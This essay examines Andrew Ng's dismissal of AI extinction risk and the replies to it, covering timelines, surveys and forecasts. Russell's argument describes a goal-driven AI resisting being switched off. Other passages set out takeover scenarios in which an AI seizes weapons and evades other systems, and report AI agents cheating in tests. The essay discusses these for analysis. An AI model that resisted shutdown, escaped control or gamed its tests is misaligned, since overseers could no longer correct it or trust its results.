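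On 6 December 2023 Ng took part in a US Senate forum on long-term risks and, in the words of Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, "preventing doomsday scenarios". There he tried to put a number on the danger. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, considers one scenario over the next 100 years, in which an AI takes over and kills everyone. It begins when one of the world's top systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, perhaps because someone asked it to reduce carbon emissions. Ng put the chance of that below 1 in 1,000. Other leading systems must then fail to notice or stop it, which he put below 1 in 100. The rogue system must also gain the means to kill every human, for instance through nuclear weapons, and he put that below 1 in 100 as well. Multiplying gives

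1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

At that rate per century, humanity could expect to wait about a billion years before dying this way.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". His figure covers only the takeover scenario. He discussed bioweapons separately and gave no number for them. Later reports, including *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), have wrongly given the figure as his odds of AI causing extinction by any route.

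Multiplying the chances also works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and Ng's statement doesn't make clear whether his figures do. An AI able to get hold of nuclear weapons would probably be good at hiding its plans too. If the second and third steps each had a chance of 1 in 10 once a system had gone rogue, the answer would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. Ng also based his figure for the first step partly on the claim that today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law, which is weak evidence about systems built later in the century.

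The statement keeps the oldest part of his position, that he sees no plausible path from AI to extinction, but much of the 2015 argument is missing. It doesn't mention sentience, and the system in the carbon example needs only a badly chosen goal. Ng also doesn't say that the danger is centuries away. The largest change is that Ng, who had said in 2015 that working on the problem wasn't productive, now asked the Senate to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out catastrophic scenarios step by step and estimate their chances. He expected the exercise to "filter out which worries are actually realistic", so he was hardly conceding the point, but he was still asking for work on the problem.

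He was less willing to have governments regulate the models themselves. A recent White House order had treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of risk. Ng compared this to regulating electric motors by horsepower, when a motor of any size can go into a dangerous medical device. He wanted rules for the device instead, and stricter rules for AI products that reach many people.

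### The charge about motives

In 2015 Ng complained about the effect of talk about killer robots, which he called a distraction. At Stanford in 2017 he went further and said that people were using it to "whitewash" job losses. In 2023 he told the Senate that some of those who warned of extinction were sincere, but that large companies had an interest in fear because it could produce licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially against open-source software. He said that non-profits could also raise money from fear, and individuals could earn speaking fees.

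He added to the list a year later in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, which suggests that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must look valuable to investors. In his 2026 letter on jobs, he applied the same reasoning to unemployment, arguing that an AI company that claims to replace an employee can set its price against a salary. In 2017 he thought stories about evil AI distracted from job losses, but by 2026 he thought AI companies gained from stories about both.

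Ng also believed his side had won the argument about extinction. In March 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he cited a study by a British group that had tested messages meant to alarm people about AI and found that the one about extinction largely failed. "Our community beat it back", he wrote. In May he said fears of extinction had lost their force.

Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that staff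 at AI companies, American lawmakers and the EU all called for limits that week, while President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Coxon's post eventually reached 150 million views, which shows that the subject was still drawing attention, though not how many viewers agreed with him.

Ng responded on Bloomberg TV on 17 September, calling the warnings "much more science fiction than science". He said that the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin, who reported the interview, had found that the posts following Coxon's were imitative rather than coordinated. Four days later, Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported a similar accusation from Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%.

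Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a passage that the public broadcaster TPT carried in a news transcript. He said many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed more fear in private. If he is right, some of them are understating their fears in public, which is hard to reconcile with a publicity campaign. However, this is one former employee's account, and it brought him a great deal of attention.

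A company's commercial interest can be a reason to distrust its warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false. Ng has interests too, since his fund invests in AI companies and he describes himself as strongly in favour of open source. In 2024 he wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about the substance should matter most.

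## How did readers and other researchers answer the comparison?

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where the dangers of advanced AI were already a regular subject, were discussing Ng's Fusion interview within about a week. Their thread was titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. UFAI is the forum's abbreviation for "unfriendly AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. The title originally had "disses" instead of "dismisses", and a commenter called Nesov objected to that word. Ng had said only that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which Nesov thought was accurate even for someone who had looked into it. But Ng had not considered whether the problem might deserve work before anybody knew how to make progress. He assumed it didn't by comparing it to overpopulation on Mars, which clearly doesn't.

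Another commenter, Vaniver, thought the interview conflated several questions, including how soon advanced AI would come, whether it would behave like the robots in films, and whether a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, an idea called "orthogonality". Ng had taken a side on the first two, but Vaniver couldn't tell what he thought about orthogonality. Vaniver also noticed that none of these questions concerned Ng's shortest objection, that he saw no fruitful problem to work on.

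Others disliked the word "evil". One wrote that if AIs could turn evil, the problem would be half solved, presumably because such a machine would first have to understand good. This commenter thought the real danger was software departing from what its makers intended, which was no further off than a self-driving car that hits a group of people to avoid a dog. A sceptic replied that every technology has accidents, and that fire burned people too, but nobody concluded that we must never light one until we had proved it safe. Someone answered that a fire doesn't improve its own design. This was a better exchange than the one about evil, because self-improvement would make AI different from other dangerous tools, though whether AI would improve itself was still speculation.

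### Bengio and LeCun

The thread also includes a comment on the Fusion article that Ng had posted on the social network Google+. He hoped "we can finally lay that argument to rest", because enough thoughtful researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had criticised the hype about killer robots and superintelligence. This comment was stronger than anything he had said about how he spent his own time.

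Bengio and LeCun had both criticised the hype. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and at least a few decades away. LeCun wrote that it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

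Neither LeCun nor Bengio shared Ng's view that work on the problem was pointless. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought, precautions and guidelines, much as biologists had set up ethics panels before genetic engineering was widely used. In a comment on V_V's LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), Vika wrote that Ng thought human-level AI was absurdly far away and forecasts beyond five years were useless, whereas LeCun and Bengio thought it was far off but approved of people thinking ahead.

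Bengio's views later moved far from Ng's, as his signing of the 2023 extinction statement showed. LeCun's views moved away from Ng's on timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an October 2024 post in which he repeated his estimate that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". That is much sooner than the centuries Ng spoke of, but it doesn't imply that LeCun had come to think human-level AI dangerous.

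### Schmidhuber's AMA

Jürgen Schmidhuber's AMA on r/MachineLearning began a few days after Ng's interview appeared, and readers asked him about the same danger. He replied that the concerns of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, "seem reasonable". He then described a possible safeguard, his own Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change serves its original goals. Its makers therefore get one chance to give it the right goals. But he added that other people would give their machines different goals, and that the machines would compete.

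His other answers, which FastML collected, are less reassuring than he seems to have intended. He guessed that there was no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans. He hoped they would be interested mainly in each other and would move out to the asteroid belt, where resources are far richer. He pointed out that people are much smarter than ants and don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes". But a machine that wanted something on Earth might treat people the way we treat those few ants.

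These answers show that the forum's users were asking about the danger that spring, but the answers are one guest's opinions, not a reply to Ng. It is not known how the forum's readers reacted to the Mars comparison.

### Alexander's counter-list

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to a series of articles that cited Ng and LeCun as evidence that real AI researchers weren't worried. His Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists researchers who were worried, and he included only respected scientists with several strong statements on record. The list includes Russell, Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, as well as two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had predicted a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s.

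A list like this can refute the claim that no experts are worried, but it can't show how common the worry is. One reader, Harald K, compared the people on it to the astrophysicists who keep expecting to find microbes on Mars, arguing that optimists about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander answered that critics couldn't dismiss researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust.

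Alexander also argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. Sceptics said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and the leading worriers accepted both points. Some worriers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the average respondent in a survey of AI researchers, who gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Both camps also wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, without panic. Alexander cited Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who said that expecting an automated receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but still thought the stakes justified some work. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, Krakovna (2015) summed up the two camps' views in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* as agreement that "hype is bad and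 research into potential risks is good".

That describes LeCun and Horvitz well and is close to what Ng told the Senate in 2023, but it doesn't fit Ng's position in 2015. Alexander quoted the Fusion article's introduction but didn't discuss Ng's argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the problem, replied to Ng directly. His list of such replies, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015), gives the points at issue as "Timelines, malevolence confusion", the same two raised on LessWrong.

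### Russell's trip to Mars

The best-known reply to the comparison itself came from Russell four years later. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues that the right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Put as a formula, with the danger *T* years away and a solution needing *L* years of work, people must start within

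*T* − *L* years.

Ng estimated *T* at "hundreds, maybe thousands of years." That estimate justifies waiting only if *L* is much smaller, and Ng didn't estimate *L*.

Russell also thought the comparison was misleading. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, but companies and governments were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, with little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. He wrote that a fairer comparison would be sending everyone to Mars without planning for air, water or food.

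Russell also answered the complaint about evil. A machine needs no malice or will to live to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal people gave it once it is off. Ng therefore can't conclude that software won't turn on us just because it isn't sentient. The argument assumes a machine that pursues a fixed goal and plans well enough to identify the switch as an obstacle, and Russell's remedy was to stop building machines with fixed goals.

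There is a good reply to the asteroid comparison, though Ng doesn't seem to have made it. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path decades ahead, and the physics of deflecting it will not change. But in 2015 nobody knew what kind of program advanced AI would be, so researchers might have worked on controlling the wrong kind. The safety of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, depends on proofs about code, but the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks with enormous numbers of learned parameters, and nobody can prove much about what those will do. David McAllester, a researcher on Alexander's list, had offered a version of this reply. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for methods of keeping later systems friendly.

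Waiting for the test bed works only if the safe stage lasts long enough. Alexander saw this as the main real disagreement, between those who thought society could deal with the problem when it arrived and those who feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI jumps from roughly human ability to far beyond it, leaving no time to prepare. Some preparation, such as training researchers, is also hard to speed up later, even if the researchers' first ideas turn out wrong. So Ng's reply is a better argument for starting small and staying flexible than for not starting.

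### How soon?

Russell liked to counter confident predictions that a breakthrough was far off with a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One case proves little, since many expected breakthroughs never came. By late 2026, however, there was direct evidence about the pace of AI.

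METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

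The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), whose 2015 article had prompted Alexander's list, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with AI companies' internal figures on the work their models do. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

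A gap of that size sounds devastating, but steady doubling closes it quickly. At METR's rate, a 33-fold overestimate delays any given level of ability by

3.6 × log<sub>2</sub> 33 ≈ 18 months.

Naam also found that the gap was widening, which would make the delay longer. But the gap would have to widen enormously for the delay to reach the centuries Ng suggested.

The AI Futures Project gives the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably have AI systems it would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching the research milestone before 2029.

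The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important input to the forecast. METR also wrote that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns by the start of December, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news.

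Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Even that is only 25 years after Ng's remark, far short of "hundreds, maybe thousands of years". The evidence on timing has gone heavily against Ng, although he did say that he didn't know, and all of these dates are still forecasts.

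### Was there anything useful to do?

Ng's claim that nobody could work productively on the problem looked more plausible in 2015 than it did soon afterwards. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down a goal for it. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and the system learned the goal from their choices. Developers later used the same approach to make chatbots follow instructions. The work addressed the difficulty of specifying a goal correctly, which Russell had described, and it used learning methods that mostly existed when Ng made his remark. It also suited Ng's preference for practical work over theory.

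There is some sign that safety work affects today's systems. *The Wire* summarises a TechCrunch report of December 2026 that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less in independent tests than those of rival developers. If that is right, cheating is probably not inherent to the technology. But the summary doesn't give the cause, which could be anything from deliberate safety training to generally better models, and agents that cheat less than their rivals may still cheat often.

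None of this shows that anyone can control a system smarter than its makers. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were "not on track" to align the AI researchers they expected in 2027, meaning to make these systems reliably pursue what people want. They were criticizing how far the work has got. Ng's defenders can still argue that the early effort achieved too little to matter, but it is harder to defend the claim that there was nothing to do.

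### How likely?

Even a small chance of extinction can mean many deaths. Ng's 2023 estimate for one scenario, an AI takeover that kills everyone within a century, was 1 in 10 million. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

(1/10,000,000) × 8,000,000,000 = 800,

or eight a year. Road accidents kill more than a million people every year, so anyone who accepts Ng's figure has a reasonable case for worrying about other things first. The sum leaves out everyone who would otherwise be born later, and people who count them get a far larger number.

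A reader of Alexander's post compared AI risk to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by threatening an enormous harm that almost certainly isn't real. Another replied that the comparison fails because researchers in the field don't think the chance of harm is tiny. Surveys support the reply, with some reservations. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. One version of the question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

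A 5% chance is 500,000 times Ng's figure, but the questions were different. The researchers could count disaster by any route and at any time, including a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The answer also depends on who is asked. At the Harvard event that gave the 2026 paper its title, the audience's median was around 50% before anyone had spoken. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey, and its *FAQ* replies to critics that four versions of the question gave similar results, with three medians of 5% and one of 10%. This consistency shows that the wording didn't produce the answer, but not that researchers are good at estimating such things.

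O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) didn't ask for probabilities in the newest large survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, because they argue that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. Instead, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in a summer 2024 survey with 4,260 usable responses. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. This is good evidence for Ng's view that most people in the field have nearer concerns, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something already happening.

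Forecasts of a smaller catastrophe allow a firmer comparison, because they specify a threshold and a date. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, not all of them researchers, about an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median chance by 2100 of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even the slow case implies at least 16 million expected deaths, 20,000 times Ng's 800. The gap is partly because the experts could include AI-assisted bioweapons, for which Ng gave the Senate no number.
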